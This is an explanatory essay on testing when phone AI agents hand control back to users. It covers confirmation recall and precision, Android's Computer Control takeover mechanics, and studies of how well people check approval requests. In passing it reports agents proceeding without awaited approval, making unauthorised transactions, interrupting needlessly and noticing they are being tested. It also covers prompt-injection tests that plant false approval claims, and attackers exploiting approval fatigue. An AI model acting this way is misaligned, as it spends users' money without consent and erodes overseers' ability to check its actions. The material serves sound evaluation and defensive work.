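The tester starts with a set of errands and a written rule, such as Google's two lists. Two people should separately mark which steps in each errand need a handoff and what kind, because they will disagree about some steps. In the coffee order, one labeller may want a confirmation for the address change, while another may think it's enough for the user to see the address at checkout. The tester has to settle these disagreements before the run, or the agent will lose points for following a reasonable rule.

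Category names can also be misleading. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists organising files and making appointments as examples of "transactions", so a test of transactions in that sense could include no payments.

The tester can show the agent fixed screenshots, as Wu and colleagues did for VeriOS, or let it carry out whole errands on a phone with test accounts. With screenshots, every agent faces the same checkout pages, including those a weak agent would never reach. A live run shows what happens after a mistake, but agents take different routes through an app, so the labels for where to stop have to describe effects instead of particular screens. For a coffee order, the label might be "before the tap that places the order, once the price and address are final". An agent that asks "Shall I order your coffee?" before opening the app hasn't met that requirement.

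At each step, the agent makes a correct handoff, misses one, makes a needless one or rightly carries on. Two other outcomes should be recorded separately. The agent may make the wrong kind of handoff, such as asking for confirmation at a login page and then typing the password itself. It may also get lost before it reaches the checkout, which is neither a missed handoff nor a pass. The tester should therefore report how many of the labelled steps the agent reached, because an agent that rarely gets as far as paying will otherwise look safe.

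A test should give an agent credit for requesting approval only if the agent waits for the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model. Astra often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) when the only replies were automated messages. The exercise didn't involve phones, but testers of phone agents can check for the same fault by having the simulated user answer late or not at all.

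### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of required handoffs that the agent makes. Precision is the share of the agent's handoffs that were required. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary steps at which the agent stops.

recall = correct handoffs / (correct handoffs + missed handoffs)

precision = correct handoffs / (correct handoffs + needless handoffs)

false-alarm rate = needless handoffs / steps that need no handoff

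Suppose a test has 10,000 steps, of which 300 need a handoff. The agent has a recall of 92%, the figure OpenAI reported for the first Operator, and an assumed false-alarm rate of 2%.

| | Agent stops | Agent carries on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step needs a handoff | 276 | 24 | 300 |
| Step needs no handoff | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
| Total | 470 | 9,530 | 10,000 |

The agent misses 24 handoffs and makes 194 needless ones, so its precision is 276/470, or 59%. Precision is low even though the agent correctly continues at 98% of ordinary steps, because there are 32 ordinary steps for every one that needs the user.

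For the same reason, better recall does little to spare the user needless interruptions. If the developer raised recall to 98%, the agent would miss only six handoffs, but 40% of its interruptions would still be needless. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut that share to 26%.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures because an agent that never stopped would make the right choice at 97% of steps, close to this agent's 97.8%.

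Precision also depends on the mix of steps in the test. If half of the 10,000 steps needed a handoff, the same agent would make 4,600 correct handoffs and 100 needless ones, for a precision of 98%. Test sets often contain far more payment and login pages than ordinary use does, so their precision figures can be much higher than users would see. A tester can instead measure recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculate precision for a realistic mix.

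### Errands with more than one stop

Recall measures single steps, but the user cares about the whole errand. If the agent makes each required stop with probability 0.92, and the stops are independent, it makes both stops in a two-stop errand with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. The probability of making every stop falls to 0.78 with three stops and 0.66 with five.

The misses are probably not independent, since an app with an odd design may confuse the agent at both the login and the checkout. The agent would handle 92% of errands correctly if it always missed both stops or neither, and 84% if it never missed both in the same errand. The 0.85 is therefore close to the worst case for two stops, but a developer who quotes 92% for the whole errand is assuming the best case.

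A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that an agent stops reliably. An agent that misses one payment in ten has a 4% chance of stopping at all 30 payments in a test. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 payment steps without a miss. Running the same coffee order 300 times isn't enough, because every run uses the same app and checkout page.

### OpenAI's confirmation rates

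OpenAI has published confirmation rates since Operator, but the 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Operator's 92% confirmation rate came from 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, or about 30 tasks per category if the categories were equal in size. When OpenAI (2025) reran the test after moving Operator to a newer model, o3, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the set. If the set had only about 30 transactions, the result doesn't rule out a miss rate of several per cent.

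OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) covers an agent that combined Operator's browsing with a research tool. The agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. The card also gives 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, down from the 92% and 94% originally published for them, respectively. I wouldn't read anything into a gap of one or two points between models when the same model's score can change that much from one publication to the next.

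OpenAI also considers the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were "false negatives", presumably cases where the agent did ask but the grading missed it. Testers can have people review every recorded miss, but they should also have some recorded successes reviewed, because correcting only the misses can only raise the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a new version of the test and a change in how the model learns when to ask for confirmation. Training had built a single confirmation policy into earlier models. From GPT-5.4 on, the model follows a general policy for high-risk actions together with instructions that a developer can edit. The table therefore has two parts, whose figures can't be compared. The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

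| Model | Test | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Overall or "general" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Old | Not given | Not given | 92% |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | Old | 100% | Not given | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Old | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | New | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | New | 100% | 98% | 94% |
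| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | New | 98% | 99% | 93% |

Scores on the new test have barely changed in these months, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, did slightly worse on payments than its predecessors. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that is a real decline, because OpenAI gives the number of test cases only for the 607-task set. It also doesn't state whether people or a model graded any of the confirmation tests, or define the 2026 scores, which are probably recall, as in 2025. The tests cover browsers and other computer use, and none of the results comes from a phone.

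The perfect scores for financial transactions may also leave out the most dangerous transactions. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse transfers between financial accounts altogether, and in a separate test the agent refused 89% of high-stakes tasks of this kind. A confirmation test built on ordinary purchases wouldn't show what the agent did in the other 11%.

The policy is now written in editable instructions, so a score measures the model and the instructions together. A phone maker that uses one of these models with its own rules can't rely on OpenAI's figure and has to run the test again.

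### Needless handoffs get less attention

These tables contain no false-alarm rate. For refusals, OpenAI measures both kinds of error, and it reported in 2025 that moving Operator to o3 cut the rate of unwarranted refusals from 0.3 to 0.13. For confirmations during computer use, it reports only how often the model asked when it should have.

OpenAI reported on "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" for GPT-5.4, using a sample based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It lists this among deceptive behaviours, alongside a model's misuse of its calculator tool. This is closer to a needless handoff, but asking an unnecessary question in a chat is different from a phone agent stopping partway through a coffee order to ask whether to scroll down.

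Stronger models can still stop unnecessarily. In its developer guidance, OpenAI warns that Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and may stop where the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The guidance includes a prompt to adjust this behavior but gives no figure for how often it happens.

Google warns that Gemini may make purchases the user didn't approve and may ask the user to take over when it doesn't need to. Its help page gives no rate for either error, so a Pixel owner can't tell from it whether to expect an unapproved purchase once in a hundred orders or once in a hundred thousand.

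### Measuring what the agent did

For Astra, OpenAI also tested models in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging and web browsing, and counted outcomes that the user hadn't authorised. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI tested the models with and without the default confirmation policy.

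| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The percentages probably refer to the tasks in which an unauthorised transaction was possible. They can't be shares of all tasks, because Sol's overall rate of unwanted outcomes without the policy was only 18.8%.

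A written policy cut Sol's failure rate by four-fifths. Astra's behaviour depended much less on the policy. Even with it, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one case in 23, and its rate of leaking data was about the same with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

Sol's 7.4% is far below the 98% it scored for confirming financial transactions, but the numbers come from different tests and don't contradict each other. I would trust the harder test more to show what happens when an app is confusing. However, an agent could do well on it by stopping constantly, so a phone test should record both the outcome and the number of interruptions.

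### What to add for unfamiliar apps, languages and layouts

An agent may recognize the checkout screen in one café's app but not checkouts in general. To detect this, testers should keep whole apps out of the training data and test the agent on those, because new errands in a familiar app lead through the same screens. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with GPT-5.4. The model's prompt injection tests came from the same data as its training, so they couldn't show how it would handle new attacks. After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI built some of the tests of whether that model respects restrictions. A phone maker could similarly test its agent on apps released after the agent's training ended.

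The tester should also run the same errand in each supported language, and with the request in one language and the app in another. According to Google's help page, screen automation was available in Korea but only in English, so a user there might well make a request in English for an app whose buttons are in Korean. Native speakers should label the screens, since a translated button may not make clear whether it opens the cart or places the order. The tester should report recall separately for each language, because an average could hide a weakness in one of them.

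App developers also move buttons, and users change their phones' settings. With large text, the total may slide off the bottom of the checkout page, so the screen shows a button but no price. The tester can run each errand with large text, in dark mode and on a small screen, and compare the results step by step with those from the ordinary version. The tester should also repeat a smaller set of payment and login steps whenever a supported app is updated, since the update may have changed the pages tested earlier.

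### Hostile text and payments in disguise

To test for prompt injection, the tester can plant instructions in places that other people control, such as a café's menu, a review or a message from the driver. One useful test is a planted claim that the user has already approved the order. The agent should still stop before paying. Each hostile errand needs a harmless version, as in MobileGrail's paired recordings, so that an agent doesn't earn a good score by treating every review as an attack and handing the phone back.

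Testers need to try each attack more than once, because an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure whether the attack achieved its goal, but a phone tester also needs to know whether the agent asked the user during the attempt.

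One-tap checkouts are harder to label than ordinary payment pages because the button may read "Reorder", "Get it now" or "Start free month", with no card number or total on the screen. "Reorder" fills the cart in one café's app and buys the coffee in another. People who label screenshots by appearance can make the same mistake as the agent, and the test will then record a missed handoff as a correct step. The tester should use accounts with a saved card and, as in MobileGrail's test environment, trace every charge, order and subscription back to the tap that caused it. Pairs of apps in which the same button text has different effects would test whether the agent can identify the final tap.

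A bank's security check can also hide a missed handoff. If the agent taps "pay" without asking the user and the bank then demands a fingerprint, no money moves, but the agent has still failed to stop. The tester should count that tap as a missed handoff and repeat the task with a payment method that needs no such check.

Finally, a model may notice that it is in a test. In simulated coding work based on tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That work has no comparable figure for phones, but an imitation café app with three products and a customer called Test User could also make a model suspect a test. Results are easier to trust when the test uses real apps, ordinary-looking accounts and requests worded the way users type them, although any completed purchases will cost real money.

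## Passing the screen to the user and taking it back

Once an agent has stopped at the right step, the phone still has to show that step to the user. Suppose Gemini has reached the login page of the café's app while the user reads the news on the same phone. The login page is on a display the user can't see, so Android has to bring it to the screen they're using. Afterwards, the agent has to continue from whatever state the user left the app in.

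### Permission to operate the app

Gemini's screen automation relies on Computer Control, Android's framework for preinstalled assistants. An assistant needs a privileged permission, `ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL`, to request a session, during which it may operate other apps. According to Google, the assistant can name up to six apps for each session and use them one after another. Developers don't have to change those apps.

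utzcoz, a developer who published an analysis of Android's source code, reports that only assistants signed with certificates the system recognises can hold this permission. An ordinary agent from an app store therefore can't get it by asking the user.

When the assistant requests a session, Android asks the user whether to allow it this time, always allow it or refuse. "Ask every time" was the default when 9to5Google looked at a test version of Android 16, and Singh had to give permission separately for each app. The assistant can't use Computer Control to press "Allow" itself, because it has no session until the user agrees. This consent only lets Gemini operate the café's app, so choosing "Always allow" doesn't approve any future order.

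According to utzcoz, Android never lets its own permission dialogs open during a session, so the agent can't give the café's app access to the user's location. Under a stricter setting, only the apps the assistant named at the start can open. A checkout that switches to the user's bank app for approval could then fail if the assistant hadn't named that app.

Google's guide gives a limit of one session at a time, but utzcoz found a limit of five in the code. The limit of five may be outdated, or Google may not use it in practice. Developers should plan for one session, which means a coffee order waiting for its user can hold up every other task.

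### The virtual display and its mirror

After the user agrees, Android creates a virtual display with its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard. The café's app runs there with the data it already has on the phone, including any saved login or card. Android hides the on-screen keyboard on this display because the agent inserts text directly into text fields.

To show the user what is happening, Android creates another virtual display that mirrors the first. The assistant puts this mirror in a window on the phone's real screen. The mirror can be view-only, or the assistant can make it interactive so that Android forwards the user's touches to the café's app.

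The forwarding code has to convert the coordinates of each touch, since the window is usually smaller than the display it copies. Suppose the virtual display is 1080 pixels wide, and the window shows it at a width of 540 pixels with a blank margin of 50 pixels on the left. If the user touches the window 250 pixels from its left edge, the code subtracts the margin and doubles the result, so the touch lands 400 pixels from the left edge of the café's app.

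### From the pause to the next screenshot

At the login page, the agent stops tapping and Gemini sends the user a notification. The user taps "View progress" to open the live view. 9to5Google describes this as a shrunken version of the app with a line about the current step, such as "Setting the pickup time", and "Stop task" and "Take control" buttons. After pressing "Take control", the user can operate the app.

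The assistant has to stop tapping while the user controls the screen. utzcoz describes nothing in the framework that blocks the assistant's taps while the mirror is interactive, so an assistant that failed to pause could press a button while the user was typing.

Android also has a more complete way to return an app. In a copy of the source code hosted by e Foundation, which develops a version of Android, the function `handOverApplications` moves every app in the session from the virtual display to the user's main display. It moves them as tasks, Android's term for the stack of screens a user has open in an app, so the café's checkout should arrive with the cart intact. According to the comment in the code, the assistant can no longer automate those tasks, but the session stays active and the assistant can launch new apps in it.

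The two methods have different consequences for the user and the agent.

| | The user works in the mirror | Android moves the app to the main screen |
|---|---|---|
| Where the app runs | On the virtual display | On the phone's real screen |
| Can the assistant still take screenshots of the app? | Apparently yes | No |
| Can the agent continue from the same screen? | Yes | No |
| What happens to other apps in the session | They stay where they are | They move too |

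Mirroring is better for a short interruption mid-errand, such as accepting the café's new terms. Moving the app makes more sense at the final payment, when the agent has nothing left to do. That fits 9to5Google's report that Gemini prompts the user to open the app itself and press the order button. But Google's documents don't identify the mechanism behind "Take control", and utzcoz connects manual control with both methods.

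Choosing between mirroring and moving the app is harder for a login. The mirror is the better fit for an agent that needs to continue afterwards, but the user has to type a password on a display that hides its keyboard, and the mirror's code, as utzcoz describes it, forwards only touches. An assistant would have to supply its own keyboard, or move the app out of the session for the login and reopen it there afterwards. The session has no function for moving the app back, so the app might reopen on its home page.

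The agent also needs a signal that the user has finished, and Google's browser agents have a button for this. In Gemini Agent, the user taps "End control" and then "Resume" (*Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*). In Chrome, the user clicks "Resume" or "Give back task" (*Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*). Google's June 2026 instructions for Android apps end with "Complete your steps" and don't mention such a button.

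A button for returning control is safer than having the agent guess when the user has finished. To notice that the login page has gone, the agent would have to keep taking screenshots while the user typed. It might also resume too early, for instance when the user had only opened the "forgot password" page.

Before continuing, the agent should take a new screenshot and discard any tap it had planned before the pause. It also has to let the page load. In the version utzcoz examined, Android reports that the screen has settled 2 seconds after a tap, 2.5 seconds after a swipe or 3 seconds after an app launch, if the agent does nothing else in the meantime. These timers are fixed, so on a slow connection Android can report a settled screen while the delivery fee is still loading. Before relying on a price, the agent should therefore check that the page shows a complete total.

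### How a session ends

A session ends when the assistant closes it, the assistant's process dies or Android ends it. The user can also press "Stop task". Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) says automation stops as soon as the task is finished.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If Gemini has put two coffees in the cart, they may still be there when the user next opens the app. An order the agent has already placed goes ahead unless the user cancels it with the café.

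### Is "Take control" available on the Pixel 10?

Reports from November 2026 conflict on whether Pixel 10 owners can take over a task. Singh published a hands-on test on 27 November and writes that the user can stop the task or take over. A day later, 林 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦* that Google's help page excluded the Pixel 10 from "Take control" for the time being, though owners could still stop a task.

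The Pixel 10 used to have the "Take control" button. Android Authority's *First the Galaxy S26 series, now Gemini task automation is rolling out* (2026) described it in March, and the June version of Google's help page listed the phone as supported and didn't exclude it from the feature. Google's page therefore seems to have changed between June and late November.

林's report is the better source for Google's position at the end of November, because it cites the help page as it stood that day. Singh may still have had the button. He also found that Google's documentation described a Gemini setting his phone didn't have, and he complained that Google switches features on erratically from its servers. The documentation evidently doesn't always match the phones, so a Pixel 10 owner may find the button but can't rely on it being there when starting an errand.

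As 林 describes it, the restriction applies to taking over directly in the task window. The user can still pay by opening the café's app and placing the order there.

A login in the middle of an errand is more awkward. If "Take control" is missing, the user should:

1. Press "Stop task" in the notification.
2. Open the café's app and log in.
3. Check the cart and the list of recent orders.
4. Finish by hand, or give Gemini a new request that takes account of what is already in the cart.

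The new login should carry over to the next session, because Gemini uses the app's existing data. Logging in before making the request would avoid the interruption.

The new request should be precise. According to 林, when Singh asked Gemini to reorder a coffee, it at one point added everything from the old order. 林 suggests specifying one coffee, excluding the other items and telling Gemini to ask if something is out of stock. If a task was stopped, the user can add that the coffee is already in the cart.

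### Open-AutoGLM waits on the real screen

Open-AutoGLM has a simpler takeover. Its program usually runs on a computer and operates the phone's real screen, so there is no virtual display or mirror. The user logs in on the phone with its normal keyboard while the callback, a replaceable function that handles takeovers, waits for them to press Enter.

The app never moves between displays, so the agent can continue from the screen the user leaves. But the user can't read the news on the phone while the agent orders coffee. They also have to notice the message on the computer, unless the developer writes a callback that sends a notification to the phone.

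Pressing Enter signals only that the wait is over, so a better callback could offer "Done", "I couldn't do it" and "Cancel the order", and pass the user's choice to the model.

### What the agent may see while the user types

A takeover is meant to keep the password from the agent, but whether it does depends on what the agent can still capture in screenshots. If the user takes over through the mirror, the café's app stays on the display that the agent can capture. A screenshot may reveal only the length of a password, because password fields usually show dots, but a card number normally appears in full. If Android moves the app to the main screen, the session's screenshot function no longer captures it.

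Google (2026) writes on its Gemini privacy page, updated on 26 October, that Gemini takes screenshots "during automation" and that they can include anything visible in the app. If the user has left the "Keep activity" setting on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. The page doesn't specify whether a takeover counts as automation, but it tells users to avoid screen automation for tasks involving sensitive information.

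OpenAI more clearly promised that Operator would not collect or screenshot what the user entered while in control. Open-AutoGLM's sample program takes no screenshots during a takeover simply because it does nothing until the callback ends. If the user presses Enter to end the takeover while their card number is still visible, the program will capture the number in its next screenshot and send it to the model.

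When a user shares a chat from Google's Gemini Agent, the public link includes screenshots of what Gemini did in the browser, so anything sensitive in them reaches more people than the user may expect. Gemini in Chrome can avoid some user takeovers because Google Password Manager can, with the user's permission, sign in to a site without sharing the password with Gemini.

A phone maker can test its own agent by typing an invented card number during a takeover and then searching every stored screenshot and model request for it. The search should include the first screenshot after the user hands back control. The agent can keep the number out of that screenshot by waiting until the card form has closed before taking it.

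### Faults to test when the agent resumes

During a takeover, the agent's knowledge of the task goes out of date. A tester can cause each of the following faults and check how the agent recovers.

**The login expires.** The user signs in, puts the phone down and returns after the café's app has logged them out. The agent may mistake the login page for a failed tap and start pressing buttons, or it may end the errand. It should ask the user to take over again, explain why, and keep a note of the chosen drink and address. Testers can reproduce the fault by logging the account out from another device. They should also test a late response to a one-time code, which may expire before anyone reads the notification. The agent can prevent this by calling the user back before it taps "Send code".

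The price can change while the agent waits for the user. For example, the checkout page showed $8 when the agent paused, but delivery costs $3 more by the time the user responds. The agent should save the items, address and total before pausing and compare them with the new screen. Approval for $8 doesn't cover $11, so the agent has to show the new total and ask again, unless the user set a limit in advance that covers it. Testers can check this by changing the price in a practice app while the request is waiting, including in the last second before the user answers.

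**The user does more than the agent asked.** Suppose the agent asks the user only to log in, but the user also swaps the latte for tea and pays. An agent that continues with its old plan may put the latte back. The agent can detect the change by comparing the cart before and after the takeover, and should normally treat it as the user's latest instruction. A guard also needs to be told about the change, or it may block the tea because the original request mentioned coffee. If the café's app could have made the change, for example by replacing an item that was out of stock, the agent should ask the user.

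**The agent repeats a finished step.** After the user has paid, many apps return to the home page and empty the cart. An agent that relies on its latest screenshot can mistake this for the start of the errand. It needs a written record of completed steps, like the one MobileGrail keeps, but that record won't include a payment the user made during the takeover, so the agent should also check the app's recent orders before it refills the cart or presses a final button. The café can help by giving each checkout a unique number and charging for each number only once. This prevents a second tap from charging the user twice for the same order, but an agent that builds a new cart will get a new number and can still buy a second coffee.

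**Nobody answers.** The user may have left the phone in another room. The agent shouldn't treat silence as approval or look for another way past the login. It can send one reminder, wait until a deadline and then close the session without ordering, which frees Computer Control for other tasks. It should leave a message listing what is in the cart and what remains to be done. utzcoz reports that Android won't start a new session while the phone is locked, so the agent should offer to resume once the user has unlocked it. Testers should also shut down the assistant during the wait. Android will then close the session, and the assistant can recover the task only if it had already saved its notes.

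## Whether users check before they approve

An agent can stop at the right step, show the right screen and still order the wrong coffee if the user taps "yes" without reading. It's hard to measure how often this happens, because most of an agent's requests are sound and the user is right to approve them. The share of wrong requests that users refuse is therefore more useful than the overall approval rate. If three in every 100 requests are wrong, a careful user who refuses exactly those three approves 97% of requests, but so does a user who refuses three at random.

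Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also argues in the post for having a model, rather than the user, review commands, so it had an interest in making human review look weak.

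Anthropic tested people on dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's account of the data, people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). But a line of code is harder to judge than a coffee order, so the result may be a poor guide to how well people check actions on phones.

Other studies have measured approvals in browsers, simulated office work and a simulated day of errands. None followed people using a phone agent in daily life, so they can't show how often a Pixel owner would notice a wrong delivery address.

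### How often people refuse a wrong request

The errands in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) are the closest to what a phone agent does. Yan paid US residents who don't work in software $10 each to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that went too far, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions. Yan registered the analysis plan in advance and analysed 113 of the 121 complete submissions.

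One group of 34 people decided on every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching requests (40.3%). They also approved 94% of the required actions, so they weren't just approving or refusing everything. For a second group of 44, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. This group approved 46.1% of the overreaching requests.

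"Overreaching" requests here are those outside the assigned task, and they aren't always unwanted. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Without the airport call, the group's approval rate for overreaching requests falls to 32%.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless in isolation. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file. A coffee order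 can go wrong in the same way if the agent enters the wrong address early on and later asks only whether to pay the café.

In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were wrong. The 20 people who saw only a short description of the next action approved 66 of 120 wrong requests (55.0%) and 110 of 120 correct ones (91.7%).

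Wrong requests were far more common in both studies than they should be with a working phone agent. People who have just caught one error probably read the next request more closely, so the results may overstate how often users would refuse wrong requests in daily life. But the participants weren't risking their own money or messages, so they may have taken less care than usual.

### Looking only where the agent looks

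A user can also read the request and miss a problem on the page behind it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a preselected option or an extra item slipped into the cart. On a desktop browser, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

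Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the design in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows better results in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each version of a task, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

Some of the improvement may be due to the agent. All the supervisors avoided the site with the extra cart item, compared with 70% of people working alone. But Operator had avoided it without help in an earlier phase of the study, so the supervisors may only have had to let the video run. The five designs where Operator stopped to ask the user in that phase are a better test of supervision.

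| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected option | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On average, people avoided these designs 33% of the time when acting alone and 54% when supervising an agent. The designs still worked in nearly half of the supervised cases.

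When the agent explicitly asked for approval, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action. Between requests, they mostly accepted what it did. Their attention narrowed to the agent's choices, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One participant hadn't seen any product except the one the agent clicked. Another accepted its choice of trash bags and realised only later that they might be too small. Reports of noticing no manipulation were also more common when people supervised the agent (66%) than when they worked alone (59%).

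Several supervisors avoided a trap without noticing it because they ended the task over something else the agent did that they disliked, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Researchers who counted only refusals would record these cases as successful checks.

### From 92 requests to 46 refusals

The share of harmful steps that get stopped is the share at which the agent asks the user, multiplied by the share of those requests the user refuses. If an agent asks at 92 of 100 harmful steps, in line with the rate OpenAI reported for the first Operator, and the user refuses half of those requests, the user stops 46 harmful steps. The other 54 go ahead, eight because the agent never asked and 46 because the user approved.

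If the developer improved the agent so that it asked at 98 steps instead of 92, users would stop 49, only three more. If users instead refused three-quarters of the original requests, they would stop 69. The table replaces the assumed 50% with refusal rates from the studies.

| Study and setting | Wrong requests refused | Harmful steps stopped out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, simulated errands, user decides on every action | 59.7% | 55 |
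| Yan, simulated errands, model approves some actions first | 53.9% | 50 |
| Hossain and colleagues, simulated office tasks, plain prompt | 45.0% | 41 |
| Anthropic's test as reported by Hyrax, coding commands | 13.6% | 12 |

These results are not forecasts for phones, partly because each study defines a wrong request differently. The studies also cover only approvals of an agent's actions. None tested whether people read the address line more carefully when they take over and press the payment button themselves.

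### When asking more often lowers safety

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer who makes the agent ask about everything is relying on users to check the hundredth request as carefully as the first.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A reviewer catches every harmful action until the number of reviews reaches a limit, called the capacity, and then gets less reliable:

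chance of catching a harmful action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Asking the user more often can let more harmful actions through. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and every tenth one is harmful. If a guard asks about every action, then under the formula the user has a good chance of catching the early harmful ones but only a 20% chance of catching each of the last four. On average, 4.8 get through. If another guard asks about only 25 actions and misses two harmful ones, the user is still fresh and catches the other eight, so only two get through.

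Turan simulated a guard on 125 coding actions. With a capacity of 25, the guard at its best setting asked about roughly 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when it asked about every action. With a capacity of 50, it let 22% through at its best setting and 39% when it asked about every action.

Turan measured only the guard's side of this, by comparing a language model's risk scores for the 125 actions with labels assigned by hand. The reviewer's fatigue was simulated, and Turan points out that the shape of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The paper also measures how much reviewers disagree about risk, but those reviewers were three personas played by a language model. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the 64% figure doesn't show how often a phone agent should ask.

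In Anthropic's test, according to Hyrax, real people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the idea of fatigue, although sessions with so many prompts may differ in other ways. The low early rate also shows that Turan's fresh reviewer, who catches everything, is unrealistically good.

Yan's results don't show the same pattern. People who decided on all 18 actions approved slightly fewer overreaching requests than those who saw only ten. But 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and in Turan's formula they would have no effect with a capacity of 25.

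The formula also doesn't account for breaks between requests. A phone user might get five requests while ordering coffee and none for the next six hours. Nobody has measured whether five requests in quick succession make people careless, or how quickly their attention recovers.

Frequent requests can also lead users to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't include enough information (some reports had both problems). The reports show how approval fails but not how often, because they are complaints, and people rarely post online about reading a prompt and refusing it.

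Fatigue could also help an attacker. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard asks the user to approve 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard asks for approval of 26%, the simulated user is still alert after those 50 actions and stops the attack. On a phone, an attacker might try to use a malicious page to trigger a series of trivial confirmations before the one that changes the address.

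### Showing what the action will do

Requests are more effective when they include the facts that would reveal a mistake, but many leave them out. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The request "Continue in the café's app?" has the same fault.

Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of an approval request, each with 20 people.

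| What the request showed | Wrong requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quotes the user's instruction and names the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states that the file was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with the instruction. The user can check the statement by opening the recorded steps behind it.

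Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Wrong approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first version and the log, and by another 8.3 when the researchers rearranged the same facts. After adjustment, the estimated reduction from rearranging was 7.9 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so rearranging may have had no effect. The researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

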